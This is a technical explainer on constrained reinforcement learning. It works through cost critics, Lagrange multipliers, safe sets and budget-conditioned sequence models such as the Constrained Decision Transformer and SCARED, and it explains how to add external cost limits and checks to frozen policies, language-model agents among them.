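# Adding cost critics and other safety checks to policies that have none

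## What constrained reinforcement learning keeps beside the policy

Reinforcement learning trains a system, the agent, to make a series of decisions by rewarding good outcomes. At each step the agent observes its situation (the state), takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second signal, a cost, for events that ought to be rare, such as collisions, and looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that keep total cost within a limit. To enforce the limit, researchers usually train or compute other components alongside the policy, such as a predictor of future cost and a penalty weight that rises when cost is over the limit and falls when it is under.

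Many newer policies come without cost critics or other safety checks. A decision transformer, or a language model that operates software tools, picks each action by predicting the next item in a record of events, and its deployer usually receives only the predictor. To keep such a policy within a limit, someone has to add the missing parts from outside, which requires knowing what those parts do in constrained reinforcement learning.

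### The constrained problem and its budget

The standard formal model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a reward function and a distribution over starting states. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the usual extension: add one or more cost functions, each with a limit, and admit only policies whose expected total cost respects every limit. With a single cost $c$ and a limit $b$ the problem is

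$$\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le b.$$

The limit $b$ is the budget, the total cost an episode may incur, and the remaining budget is what is left of it after the costs so far. (Achiam and colleagues weight later steps less, by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. An undiscounted total is easier for someone running a deployed system, who can simply count incidents per episode.)

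Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that CMDP methods bound only the expected cost, so a policy can satisfy the constraint and still have high-cost episodes.

Suppose a courier chooses between two routes on every trip. The fast route earns a reward of 10 and has a 30% chance of an incident. Each incident has a cost of 1, so the route's expected cost is 0.3. The slow route earns 6 and never produces an incident. The budget is 0.1. Since a single trip has a cost of either 0 or 1, the budget applies to the average over many trips and allows one incident in ten.

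If the courier takes the fast route with probability $p$, the expected reward is $10p + 6(1-p) = 6 + 4p$ and the expected cost is $0.3p$. Reward rises with $p$, so the best policy uses the largest $p$ the budget allows. Setting $0.3p = 0.1$ gives $p = 1/3$ and a return of 7.33. The best policy has to choose between the routes at random, because always driving fast would incur three times the allowed cost and always driving slowly would leave the budget unused. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) points out that constrained problems often have randomised solutions, whereas an unconstrained problem always has a deterministic one.

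### The cost critic

The courier knows the expected cost of each route. An agent in a less tidy world has to learn it, and the part that does so is the cost critic, a learned function that predicts the future cost of taking a given action in a given situation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common arrangement, in which a reward critic and a cost critic sit side by side and differ only in the signal they add up. For a policy $\pi$, the cost critic approximates the expected sum of costs from the present step onward, and that sum obeys a Bellman equation, which relates the value at one step to the value at the next:

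$$Q_C^{\pi}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot\mid s,a),\ a' \sim \pi(\cdot\mid s')}\big[Q_C^{\pi}(s',a')\big].$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the action the policy takes there. For undiscounted episodes, $\gamma$ is 1 and the value after the last step is 0. After each training step, the algorithm adds the observed cost to the critic's prediction for the next state and action, then moves the old prediction part of the way towards this sum, called the target.

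Suppose all the danger of the fast route lies in a tunnel halfway along. Turning onto the route incurs no immediate cost, so a rule based only on immediate cost would allow it. The critic's value at the tunnel entrance is 0.3, and the Bellman equation propagates that value back to the depot, where the courier can still choose another route.

The superscript $\pi$ means that the critic predicts cost assuming policy $\pi$ makes all the later choices, so its predictions may no longer be accurate if the policy changes. Achiam and colleagues' algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization, accounts for this using cost advantages, where an action's advantage is its predicted cost minus the policy's average in that state. (For a courier who drives fast on 60% of trips, the average is 0.18, so the advantage is +0.12 for the fast route and −0.18 for the slow route.) At each update, the algorithm adds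 the change predicted from the advantages to the old policy's cost. It accepts a new policy only if the sum is within the limit and the new policy is close to the old one. The guarantee is approximate because the new policy can still overshoot the limit. The worst-case overshoot grows with how far an update may move the policy, and the bound accounts for the change of policy but not for errors in the critic.

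Those errors do more harm in a cost critic than in a reward critic. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*: a constant error in the reward estimates doesn't change which choice is best, but a cost estimate is compared with a fixed threshold. If the courier's critic estimates the fast route's cost at 0.2 when the truth is 0.3, the budget appears to permit that route on half of all trips, and the true expected cost is 0.15, which is over budget. This is why pessimistic estimates are used, meaning cost predictions deliberately set high to allow for the critic's error. But pessimism can reduce earnings. With an estimate of 0.4, the courier would drive fast on one trip in four and earn 7 instead of 7.33.

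### The primal-dual loop

A critic predicts cost and does nothing to limit it. In most of this literature the limiting falls to a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a price that converts cost into lost reward. The constrained problem becomes an unconstrained one with the objective

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - b\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

where $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the policy's expected total reward and cost. For the courier this is

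$$L = 6 + 4p - \lambda(0.3p - 0.1) = 6 + 0.1\lambda + p\,(4 - 0.3\lambda).$$

The sign of the last bracket determines which policy maximises $L$. Always driving fast does so while $\lambda$ is below $4/0.3 = 13.3$, and always driving slowly does so above that. At 13.3, the fast route's reward minus its weighted cost is $10 - 0.3 \times 13.3 = 6$, the same as the slow route's. The maximum of $L$ over all policies is therefore $10 - 0.2\lambda$ below 13.3 and $6 + 0.1\lambda$ above it. This maximum is lowest where the two lines meet, at $\lambda = 13.3$ and $L = 7.33$, which is again the constrained optimum.

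The two calculations agree whenever rewards are bounded and some policy meets the constraints with room to spare, as the slow route does with a cost of 0 against a limit of 0.1. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves this, where the duality gap is the difference between the two results. The result is less obvious than it may seem, because reward and cost are not convex in the policy. The proof uses the frequencies with which a policy visits each pair of state and action. Mixing the frequencies of two policies always gives the frequencies of some third policy, and both reward and cost are linear in these frequencies. Neural networks only approximate arbitrary policies, so a gap remains for them, but it shrinks as the approximation error does. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement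 Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs a problem with a positive gap, in which the transition probabilities may lie anywhere in a range and the policy must allow for the worst of them. That gap closes only when the range shrinks to a point.

Nobody knows the right price in advance, so the primal-dual loop searches for it:

1. Hold $\lambda$ fixed and improve the policy on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. With critics, as in the implementation of Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the policy maximises $Q_R - \lambda Q_C$, where $Q_R$ is the reward critic.
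2. Run the policy and measure its mean cost $\hat{J}_c$.
3. Set $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta(\hat{J}_c - b)\big)$ with a step size $\eta$, then start again.

With $\eta = 10$, exact cost measurements and $\lambda$ starting at 0, the courier drives fast for the first seven rounds. Each round has a cost of 0.3, which exceeds the limit by 0.2 and raises the multiplier by 2, so the multiplier reaches 14. The courier then takes the slow route, which has zero cost, and the multiplier falls to 13. From then on, the courier repeats a cycle of one fast round, which raises the multiplier to 15, and two slow rounds, which return it to 13.

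The average is exactly the constrained optimum, yet no single round uses the optimal policy. If the loop stops at any point and the current policy is kept, the courier either always drives fast or never does. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved the general version. Over time, the running loop produces behaviour that meets the constraints and comes close to the best reward, but the policy from any single iteration is not guaranteed to be near-optimal. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible in a third place. At the optimal multipliers every policy scores the same, so the multipliers can't be used to choose between policies. The researchers interpret the multiplier as a record of how far the agent has fallen behind on its constraint, so they make it an input to the policy and keep updating it at deployment.

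So in problems like the courier's, part of the solution is how the multiplier changes, and a copy of the policy's weights doesn't include it.

### Parts that act on single steps

The critic and multiplier together control an average. Other methods check at each step whether failure is still avoidable. They centre on the safe set, the states from which some policy can avoid failure indefinitely. Rao and colleagues distinguish it from the larger set of states where nothing has gone wrong yet. A van one metre from a wall at full speed has hit nothing, but it is already outside the safe set because braking can't prevent the crash. Lyapunov functions and barrier functions, the usual certificates in this area, turn such long-run requirements into conditions on the next step.

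| Part | What it computes | What it needs as input | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | A price on cost, raised when the budget is exceeded and lowered when it is not | Measured episode costs and the budget | After each batch of episodes, usually in training |
| Pessimistic cost estimate | A prediction of future cost, set high to allow for error | A cost critic and some measure of its uncertainty | Whenever another part uses the critic |
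| Thresholded value check | Whether the predicted cost of a proposed action fits the remaining budget | A cost critic, the proposed action and the costs so far | Before each action |
| Safe set | Whether some policy can still avoid failure from a given state | A definition of failure, plus known dynamics or a value function learned from data | Before an action that would leave the set |
| Lyapunov function | An upper bound on future cost that turns the episode budget into a condition on each step | A reference policy within budget and estimates of its future cost | At each policy update, or before each action |
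| Barrier function | A number, non-negative on the safe set, whose rate of decrease has a limit | The current state, the proposed action and the dynamics | Before each action |

A part that acts before each action also needs a fallback action, something for the system to execute when no proposed action passes.

### Policies that are only sequence models

A sequence-model policy picks the next action by predicting it from the history, and it uses no separate value estimates when deployed.

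The return-conditioned transformer learns from recorded episodes by ordinary supervised learning on the actions. Liu and colleagues describe the original, the decision transformer, as a network that takes a sequence of states, past actions and reward still to come, and outputs the next action. At deployment the operator sets the reward still to come to a target, and the network continues the sequence as episodes with that label tended to continue. Their Constrained Decision Transformer adds a target for the cost-to-go, the cost still to come in the episode. If the operator starts that target at 10 and the first steps cost 3, the input falls to 7. The target is updated like a remaining budget, but it is only another input to a network trained to imitate recorded actions.

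An in-context learner trains on many tasks, then adapts to a new one by using its growing record of attempts, without changing its weights. In algorithm distillation, researchers run a conventional reinforcement learning algorithm on many tasks, save the episodes in order of increasing skill, and train a network to predict each action from everything before it. They hope the network learns how to improve as well as the final behaviour. In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026) built a constrained version as a baseline, using learning histories from PPO-Lagrangian, a primal-dual algorithm. The saved episodes contain states, actions, rewards and costs, but not the multiplier that shaped the behaviour, so the network is trained only on the multiplier's effects. In their own method, SCARED, they train the policy directly with a reward critic, a cost critic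 and a multiplier. At test time, the policy chooses actions from the state, the history and a cost-to-go target, without using the critics.

The language-model agent is the loosest case. A program gives a language model an instruction and a transcript of the events so far, the model writes the next action as text (a command, a query, a click), and the program executes it and adds the result to the transcript. Moeini and colleagues cite evidence that language models can improve on a task when the context includes earlier attempts and their rewards, which makes them in-context learners of a sort. Most of these agents have never had a numerical cost signal.

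If one of these networks has predicted thousands of constrained episodes, it may well have formed something like an estimate of future cost in its activations. But engineers can't look up that estimate's value, compare it with a budget or correct it when it is wrong, as they can with a cost critic.

### What an external check can read

The base policy is the frozen policy that someone adds a check to. An external check is any component that changes or blocks the base policy's actions without changing its weights. A check's access level is how much it can read.

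A safety check with access only to actions receives just what the base policy proposes. A company that rents a language model through an interface that returns finished text is normally in this position. In the courier example, the check receives "fast" or "slow" for each trip and has to estimate from a log how often the courier drives fast. If the true rate is 60%, the standard error of that estimate is still about five percentage points after 100 trips.

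With access to action probabilities, the check reads 60% and 40% before the courier sets off. Not every policy provides these probabilities. For continuous actions such as steering angles, the original decision transformer outputs a single action, whereas the Constrained Decision Transformer outputs a mean and a spread. A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, which are fragments of words, so the probability of a whole command is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Two differently worded commands may also do the same thing.

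With access to hidden states, a check can read the network's internal activations, the vectors it computes on the way to an output. In practice this requires having the weights, which usually provide the other levels of access too. None of these levels determines whether the check has access to the cost, which comes from the environment or from whoever defines it.

### A frozen imitator over budget

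Now suppose the courier is a network trained on records of other couriers, who had no budget and took the fast route on 60% of their trips. If the network predicts the fast route with probability $p$, the usual training loss is $-0.6\log p - 0.4\log(1-p)$. This loss does not include cost and is smallest at $p = 0.6$. Once frozen, the imitator earns $6 + 4 \times 0.6 = 8.4$ per trip at an expected cost of $0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.18$.

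Two measures describe how badly a policy overspends. The violation rate is the share of episodes over budget. The excess cost is the mean, over all episodes, of the amount by which cost exceeds the budget, with episodes inside the budget counting as zero. For $N$ episodes with total costs $C_1, \dots, C_N$:

$$\text{violation rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[C_i > b], \qquad \text{excess cost} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(C_i - b,\ 0).$$

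| Policy | Fast trips | Return | Mean cost | Violation rate | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 0% | 6.00 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Constrained optimum | 33.3% | 7.33 | 0.10 | 10% | 0.090 |
| Frozen imitator | 60% | 8.40 | 0.18 | 18% | 0.162 |
| Always fast | 100% | 10.00 | 0.30 | 30% | 0.270 |

The constrained optimum goes over budget on one trip in ten, but it still satisfies the CMDP because its mean cost is 0.10. Violation rate and excess cost therefore cannot replace comparing the mean cost with the budget. SCARED's training penalty averages the cost before subtracting the budget, which gives an excess of 0 for the optimum and 0.08 for the imitator. Both measures also depend on how the cost is spread across trips. If every fast trip cost exactly 0.3, the imitator's mean cost would still be 0.18, but its violation rate would rise to 60% and its excess cost would fall to 0.12.

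The imitator earns a higher return than the constrained optimum, 8.4 against 7.33, so an evaluation that recorded only reward would rank it higher. But it has no way to bring its cost down, since its inputs include neither a budget nor a count of past incidents. If an operator ran the multiplier update next to it with $\eta = 10$, the multiplier $\lambda$ would rise by 0.8 every round. Yu and colleagues show that for a fixed policy whose mean cost exceeds the budget, the exact best multiplier is the largest value allowed. $\lambda$ would therefore climb to that cap and stay there, while the imitator went on driving fast on six trips out of ten because it does not take $\lambda$ as an input.

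## First test whether the policy already responds to a budget

The frozen courier could not reduce its cost because it did not take a budget as an input. Other sequence-model policies do, and some keep to it fairly well. Anyone adding an external check should find out early whether the policy responds to a budget, because a policy that becomes more careful as its budget shrinks needs fewer extra parts. The test requires only access to the policy's actions, which is the lowest access level, and the ability to set its inputs. A cost input alone is weak evidence that a policy will keep to its budget, since several published models have one and still exceed theirs.

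### How a budget enters a sequence model

The Constrained Decision Transformer is the usual design. Liu and colleagues train it on recorded episodes, labeling each step with the total reward and total cost from that step to the end of the episode. If a six-step episode had a cost of 1 at step 2 and again at step 5, its cost-to-go labels are 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0. Training raises the probability of the recorded action, given these labels and a window of recent steps.

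At deployment nobody knows the future cost, so the operator's budget takes the place of the label:

1. Set the cost-to-go $C_1$ to the budget and the reward still to come $R_1$ to a target, and observe the first state.
2. Sample an action from the network's output and execute it.
3. Observe the reward $r_t$ and cost $c_t$, then subtract them: $R_{t+1} = R_t - r_t$ and $C_{t+1} = C_t - c_t$.
4. Append the new targets, the new state and the last action to the sequence, and return to step 2.

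The program around the network subtracts each cost from the target $C_t$, and nothing in this loop halts the episode when $C_t$ reaches zero. One more incident then makes the target negative. Because costs are never negative, no training label was negative either, so the network is extrapolating when restraint matters most.

Liu and colleagues tested whether adding a cost-to-go target to an ordinary decision transformer is enough to keep it within a budget. On five simulated robot tasks with a budget of 10, its mean cost was 4.4 times the budget, and almost 12 times in the worst task. The full Constrained Decision Transformer averaged 0.72 times the budget and stayed under it in all five tasks. This version also outputs a distribution over actions instead of a single action, and it trains on extra episodes for conflicting targets.

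Suppose an operator requests a reward of 90 within a cost budget of 10, but the best recorded episode within that budget earned 70 at a cost of 8. Liu and colleagues copy that episode, add 20 to its reward labels and 2 to its cost labels to match the request, and put the copy in the training set. The network then learns to respond to impossible requests by imitating the best safe episode. Without the copies, mean cost rose to 1.54 times the budget.

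### Matching a cost target

The relabelled copies compensate for a weakness in the training objective, which Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out formally. With unlimited data and a network that can represent any policy, likelihood training produces

$$\pi(a \mid s, F) = \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(F \mid s, a)}{P_\beta(F \mid s)}.$$

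Here $\pi_\beta$ is the policy that generated the log, $F$ is the pair of reward and cost targets, and $P_\beta(F \mid s,a)$ is the probability that a logged episode ends with exactly those totals after action $a$ in state $s$. An action becomes more likely if it tends to lead to the target cost and less likely if it tends to lead to any other cost, even a lower one. A CMDP maximises reward and only limits cost, but the likelihood treats both as targets to match. If logged episodes with a cost of 3 had as much reward as those with a cost of 8, a policy with a budget of 8 should be allowed to follow the lower-cost episodes, but the network imitates those with a cost of 8.

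The formula also shows how chance can weaken a cost target. Suppose someone retrains the courier imitator on the same log with a cost target as its only extra input. In the log, 60% of trips were fast and 70% of those went well, so 82% of all trips had no incident. Given a target of 0, the network drives fast with probability $0.6 \times 0.7 / 0.82 = 0.51$, for an expected cost of 0.154. This exceeds the budget of 0.1 even though 0 is the strictest target available. Over half of the incident-free trips in the log were fast trips that happened to go well, and they have the same cost label as the slow trips.

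Bai and colleagues' guarantee therefore assumes an environment with little randomness. At each step, the outcome may depart from a deterministic rule with probability at most $\varepsilon$. From every starting state, at least a share $\alpha_F$ of logged episodes must have exactly the target totals, and the targets must fall by the reward and cost received, as in step 3 above. The expected return then falls short of its target by at most

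$$C\,\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_F} + 2\right)H^2,$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and $C$ is an unspecified constant. The bracket equals 4 if half the logged episodes match the targets and 102 if 1% do. High reward at low cost, which is what every operator wants, is often the rarest combination in the log.

The theorem gives the same bound for the target cost minus the realised cost, so for cost it limits underspending. The same reasoning probably limits overspending too, because the policy would hit both targets exactly in a fully deterministic environment, but the theorem does not cover overspending. Randomness also weakens the subtraction rule. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) note in *Beyond Hard Constraints* that tracking the exact remaining budget can enforce a cost constraint in a deterministic environment but not in a stochastic one.

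Bai and colleagues change the training to get better behaviour from the same inputs. Their Return-Cost Regularized Constrained Decision Transformer (RCDT) gives more weight to logged episodes with high return and low cost. It also trains a reward critic and a cost critic, and adds the predicted cost times a coefficient $\lambda$ to the network's loss. Because one network has to serve many budgets, $\lambda$ adjusts like a multiplier around a fixed reference level instead of the deployment budget. At deployment, RCDT uses neither the critics nor $\lambda$ and follows the same four steps as its predecessor.

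Bai and colleagues compared the Constrained Decision Transformer with RCDT on 34 benchmark tasks, at three budgets each. On the five robot tasks from the original experiments, the Constrained Decision Transformer's average cost was again below its budget. Across all 34 tasks, it exceeded the budget in 11 and RCDT did so in 5. In two of those 5, RCDT's cost was more than twice the budget. RCDT also had a higher average return in all three groups of tasks, most clearly in simulated driving, where its normalised return was 0.69 against 0.40.

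These scores divide cost by budget and average over the three budgets, which can make a policy that ignores the budget look safe. For example, a policy whose cost is always 25 has ratios of 1.25, 0.63 and 0.31 at budgets of 20, 40 and 80, so it averages 0.73 and appears safe. The average doesn't show that the cost stays the same at every budget, but a plot of cost against budget would.

### Training with and without a cost critic

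The Constrained Decision Transformer never had a cost critic, whereas RCDT was trained with one that its developers left out at deployment. Someone who receives the weights can't tell these cases apart by watching the policy act. If a critic shaped the training, the developer may still have it, and it is a starting point for an external check, though it predicts costs for the training tasks and for the policy as it was at the time. If the policy only learned to imitate logs, someone has to train a critic.

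Moeini and colleagues have two in-context learners, one of each kind. Safe AD, their algorithm-distillation baseline, uses a Constrained Decision Transformer as its network. Its PPO-Lagrangian histories cover three cost limits (0, 2.5 and 5) in a grid world, but only a limit of 0 in the robot tasks. They relied on the early, clumsy episodes to supply a range of costs. But high cost in such a log mostly goes with lack of skill, so the log contains few examples of a competent agent using a larger budget to get more reward.

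SCARED is the version with critics in training. An in-context learner has to stay within budget while it is still finding out about its task, so the constraint applies to each of $K$ successive episodes. The textbook Lagrangian would need $K$ multipliers. That fixes the number of episodes in advance, and the later multipliers receive fewer updates when runs are short, which makes training unstable. SCARED uses one multiplier for all of them:

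$$L_\Sigma(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} G(\tau_k)\Big] - \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[g_k(\pi)\big]_+, \qquad g_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_c(\tau_k)] - b.$$

$G(\tau_k)$ and $G_c(\tau_k)$ are the total reward and cost of episode $k$, and $[x]_+$ means $\max(x, 0)$. Training alternates between finding the policy that maximises $L_\Sigma$ and setting $\lambda \leftarrow [\lambda + \eta \max_k g_k(\pi)]_+$, so the worst episode determines the update to $\lambda$. The cut-off at zero stops low-cost episodes from offsetting high-cost ones. With a budget of 5, expected costs of 2 and 8 differ from the budget by −3 and 3, which would cancel in a plain sum, but the cut-off leaves an excess of 3.

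The cut-off also changes the courier's objective for a single trip to $6 + 4p - \lambda[0.3p - 0.1]_+$. At any $\lambda$ above 13.3, this objective rises until $p = 1/3$ and falls afterwards, so the constrained optimum is the only maximiser. Unlike in the ordinary primal-dual loop, a single fixed policy solves the problem, and an operator can deploy it without the multiplier.

Moeini and colleagues prove a general result about fixed points, pairs of a policy and a multiplier that the two updates leave unchanged for every sufficiently small step size. They assume that:

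- expected return and expected costs are bounded and vary continuously with the policy;
- some policy is optimal among those that satisfy every constraint;
- the version with $K$ multipliers has zero duality gap, and optimal multipliers exist.

Under these assumptions, the policy in any fixed point satisfies all the constraints and is optimal, and every optimal policy belongs to some fixed point. The first claim holds because the multiplier stays constant only if no episode's expected cost exceeds the budget. Policies that meet the constraints incur no penalty, so the one that maximises $L_\Sigma$ must have the highest return among them. The second claim holds because, with a multiplier as large as the largest of the $K$ optimal ones, no policy can increase $L_\Sigma$ by exceeding the budget.

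The SCARED paper does not prove that training reaches a fixed point. Its theorem uses expected cost, but its implementation applies the penalty to recorded episodes whose realised cost went over budget. SCARED is meant for unfamiliar tasks, but training can only optimise behaviour on the available ones, so the evidence that the budget still works on unfamiliar tasks is experimental.

### Hidden goals and obstacles

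In the simplest experiment, SafeDarkRoom, the agent starts at the centre of a 9 × 9 grid and sees only its own position. Reaching a hidden goal gives a reward of 1, and each step onto a hidden obstacle gives a cost of 1. The agent can find obstacles only by running into them, but it can avoid them in later episodes because the collisions are in its context. In training, Moeini and colleagues placed goals and obstacles mostly near the centre, choosing a cell at distance $d$ from the centre with probability proportional to $e^{-\alpha d}$. In testing, they reversed the sign of the exponent, so most goals and obstacles were near the edge.

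The two distributions provably separate completely as $\alpha$ goes to infinity. The experiments used $\alpha = 0.5$, at which any cell can still hold an obstacle in both phases. The grid and the collision cost did not change. This is a harder test than scattering new goals among old ones, but it covers only one kind of shift. A second environment applies the same shift to simulated robots, and a third tests running speeds absent from training.

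Each sweep covered 100 budgets, from 1 to 10 in the grid world, 10 to 50 for the robots with hidden obstacles, and 0 to 5 in the speed tasks. SCARED's return rose with the budget in every environment. Its highest episode cost followed the budget closely, and nearly all episodes stayed within it. The highest cost is a demanding measure because a single high-cost episode early on can raise it. However, SCARED depends on its long context. It normally uses 1,500 steps, enough for all fifty grid-world episodes, and performed poorly when Moeini and colleagues cut this to 150.

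Safe AD did not follow the budget consistently. In the grid world, its return was fairly high at low budgets and declined as the budget grew. In one of the speed tasks, cost rose and return fell as the context filled with experience. With the hidden-obstacle robots, return improved over episodes but cost did not fall.

Imitation can still produce a usable budget input, despite these results. Unlike SCARED, which has only a cost target, Safe AD was tested by raising its reward and cost targets together, so the separate effect of the budget can't be determined. Safe AD's logs also covered few cost limits. Liu and colleagues took their data from a learner whose cost limit they gradually raised, and thinned out the regions with the most data. With the reward target held fixed, their network's cost rose with the budget and stayed below it, then levelled off at budgets higher than any cost in the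 data. A simpler imitator, which received the budget as a constant and no running cost-to-go, performed adequately within the range of the data. Beyond that range, cost rose sharply in one task and reward collapsed in the others.

Keeping a policy within several budgets at once is harder. *CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026) trained robots with up to three costs: one for collisions or leaving the permitted area, one for moving too fast and one for moving too slowly. A Constrained Decision Transformer with one cost target per constraint broke at least one limit in nine of ten tasks, and did badly on combinations of budgets unlike those in its data. CORMA sets the reward target itself instead of leaving it to the operator. A small network for each constraint predicts what return is feasible under that budget, and a router weights the predictions to set the target. In a drone task, this kept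 all three costs within budget even for the combinations furthest from the data.

### Running the sweep on a deployed policy

These experiments suggest a test that an operator can run before building anything:

1. Hold the reward target, context length and sampling settings fixed. Choose budgets from zero to somewhat above the highest cost in the training log, or above the highest budget used in training.
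2. Run many episodes at each budget and count the cost from the environment. Plot mean cost against budget, with the line where the two are equal, and add the violation rate and excess cost. For an in-context learner, plot early and late episodes separately.
3. Fix the budget and raise the reward target. Cost should stay within the budget. In Liu and colleagues' version without relabelled copies, it climbed until it broke the limit.
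4. Partway through some episodes, set the remaining budget to zero although nothing has gone wrong. If behaviour doesn't change, the network is ignoring the running total.
5. Repeat the sweep on tasks that differ from training in the ways deployment will, for example with hazards in new places. If there are several budgets, vary them together.

Liu and colleagues averaged 20 episodes from each of three training runs at every budget. Sixty episodes without a violation are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true violation rate of about 5%, so testing a strict limit requires many more episodes. For a language-model agent, the closest equivalent to a budget input is a written instruction, such as a maximum number of files it may delete. The operator can change only the number between tests.

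| Realised cost as the budget rises | Likely reason | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | The network ignores the budget or has no input for it | A cost count outside the model, a cost critic, and a check that blocks or reweights actions |
| Irregular or falling | The log covers too few budgets, or the reward target interferes | The same parts, with the budget input held constant |
| Rising but above the budget | The network imitates lucky episodes, or the targets conflict | A stricter target than the real budget if one works, otherwise a check on each action |
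| Within budget over part of the range only | The log has little data elsewhere | Limits on the budgets an operator may enter, plus an outside cost count |
| Within budget on familiar tasks only | The learned response depends on features of the training tasks | A cost critic trained on data from the new tasks, and a check that uses it |
| Within budget everywhere tested | The learned response carries over to those tasks | An outside cost count and a fallback action |

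The retrained courier belongs in the third row. Its cost rises from 0.154 at a target of 0 to 0.30 at a target of 1, so it responds to the target, but no target lowers the cost to 0.1. When a stricter target works, the operator can keep adjusting it as costs come in, much as a multiplier adjusts during training.

A policy in the last row still needs the outside count and the fallback action. With 1 unit of budget left, its network may give a small probability to an action that costs 5, and the deployment loop will execute that action if the network samples it.

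## Defining the cost and keeping the running total outside the model

Counting cost outside the model requires a definition of cost. Simulated benchmarks include one, but for most language-model agents, whoever adds the checks has to write it. Every later component depends on this definition, so if it leaves out a kind of harm, none of them will reveal the omission.

### Where the cost comes from

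The simplest source of a cost is a rule or sensor in the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) uses robot tasks that add a cost of 1 for each collision or each step above a speed limit. For a software agent, the program that executes its commands could add a cost of 1 for each deleted file. These costs arrive immediately and mean the same thing in every episode, but they cover only what the rule's author thought of. For example, a cost on the delete command doesn't apply when the agent overwrites a file with an empty one. Some harms, such as driving that passengers find uncomfortable, are also hard to write as rules.

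People can judge such cases from a recording by marking an episode as safe or unsafe, or by picking the safer of two episodes, which is easier than putting a number on either. But the label describes a whole episode and arrives after it ends, so nobody can subtract it from a budget while the agent is acting. Labels are also expensive, and the people who provide them make mistakes and disagree.

A language model can read the transcript and give a verdict after every step, but the verdict depends on which model the operator chooses. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), a language model checked whether 269 user instructions had survived in summaries of coding sessions. It marked 19% of them (about 51) as missing, while a judge from a different model family marked 24.5% (about 66). If each missing instruction had a cost of 1 and the budget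 were 60, the total would be within budget according to the first judge and over budget according to the second. Both judges would also miss any harm that leaves no trace in the transcript.

The fourth source is a cost model, a network that learns from human labels to assign a cost to each step. It is fast enough to run during an episode, but it may get the size of the costs wrong even when it has learned which episodes are worse.

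### Learning a cost from comparisons

Li and colleagues' method, Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning (PbCRL), addresses this problem of size. It starts from the Bradley-Terry model, the standard way to turn comparisons into scores. If $\hat C(\tau)$ is the sum of the learned costs over episode $\tau$, the model gives the probability that a person prefers episode 1 as

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\big(\hat C(\tau_2) - \hat C(\tau_1)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

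The safe and unsafe labels determine where the limit lies. Training pushes $\hat C$ below 0 for safe episodes and above 0 for unsafe ones.

A cost model can fit both kinds of label and still underestimate the mean. Suppose three episodes cost 2, 4 and 60 against a limit of 20. Their mean is 22, which is over the limit. Estimates of 2, 4 and 30 put the episodes in the same order and on the same sides of the limit, but their mean is only 12. In practice, a few episodes often cost far more than the rest, because one accident tends to lead to others.

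PbCRL therefore adds a dead zone of width $\delta$ above the limit. The loss for a safe episode is still $-\log\sigma(-\hat C)$, but for an unsafe one it becomes $-\log\sigma(\hat C - \delta)$, so the estimate has to exceed $\delta$ instead of 0. For an unsafe episode with an estimate of 0.5, the gradient that raises the estimate grows from 0.38 to 0.62 when $\delta$ is 1. Li and colleagues prove that, from the same starting point, gradient descent on this loss always gives unsafe episodes higher costs than the ordinary loss does. The proof doesn't show that the costs rise to the right level, because that depends on $\delta$. In a navigation task with a limit of 20, policies trained on the learned cost had a true mean cost of 28.1 with no dead zone, 18.5 with $\delta = 1$ and 16.5 with $\delta = 2$.

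The dead zone is adjustable for this reason. During policy training, PbCRL collects labels for small batches of new episodes and compares two violation rates, the share that people mark as unsafe and the share with $\hat C > 0$. It then adjusts $\delta$ to reduce the difference, which updates the cost model as the policy changes. Without this online stage, the mean cost in the navigation task was 22.7. Comparing the rates is just as useful for a frozen policy, because a cost model trained on other agents' episodes may be inaccurate on the ones this policy produces. However, matching violation rates only checks how many episodes exceed the limit, not by how much.

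In all six robot tasks, PbCRL's policies had a true mean cost below the limit, whereas policies trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry model exceeded it in five. Classification accuracy would not have predicted this. In the hardest task, with a limit of 40, the ordinary model classified 82% of episodes correctly and its policy had a cost of 50.8, while PbCRL's model classified 80% correctly and its policy had a cost of 37.5. A program computed the 20,000 labels from the true costs without errors, so the results don't show how well PbCRL works with human labellers who contradict one another.

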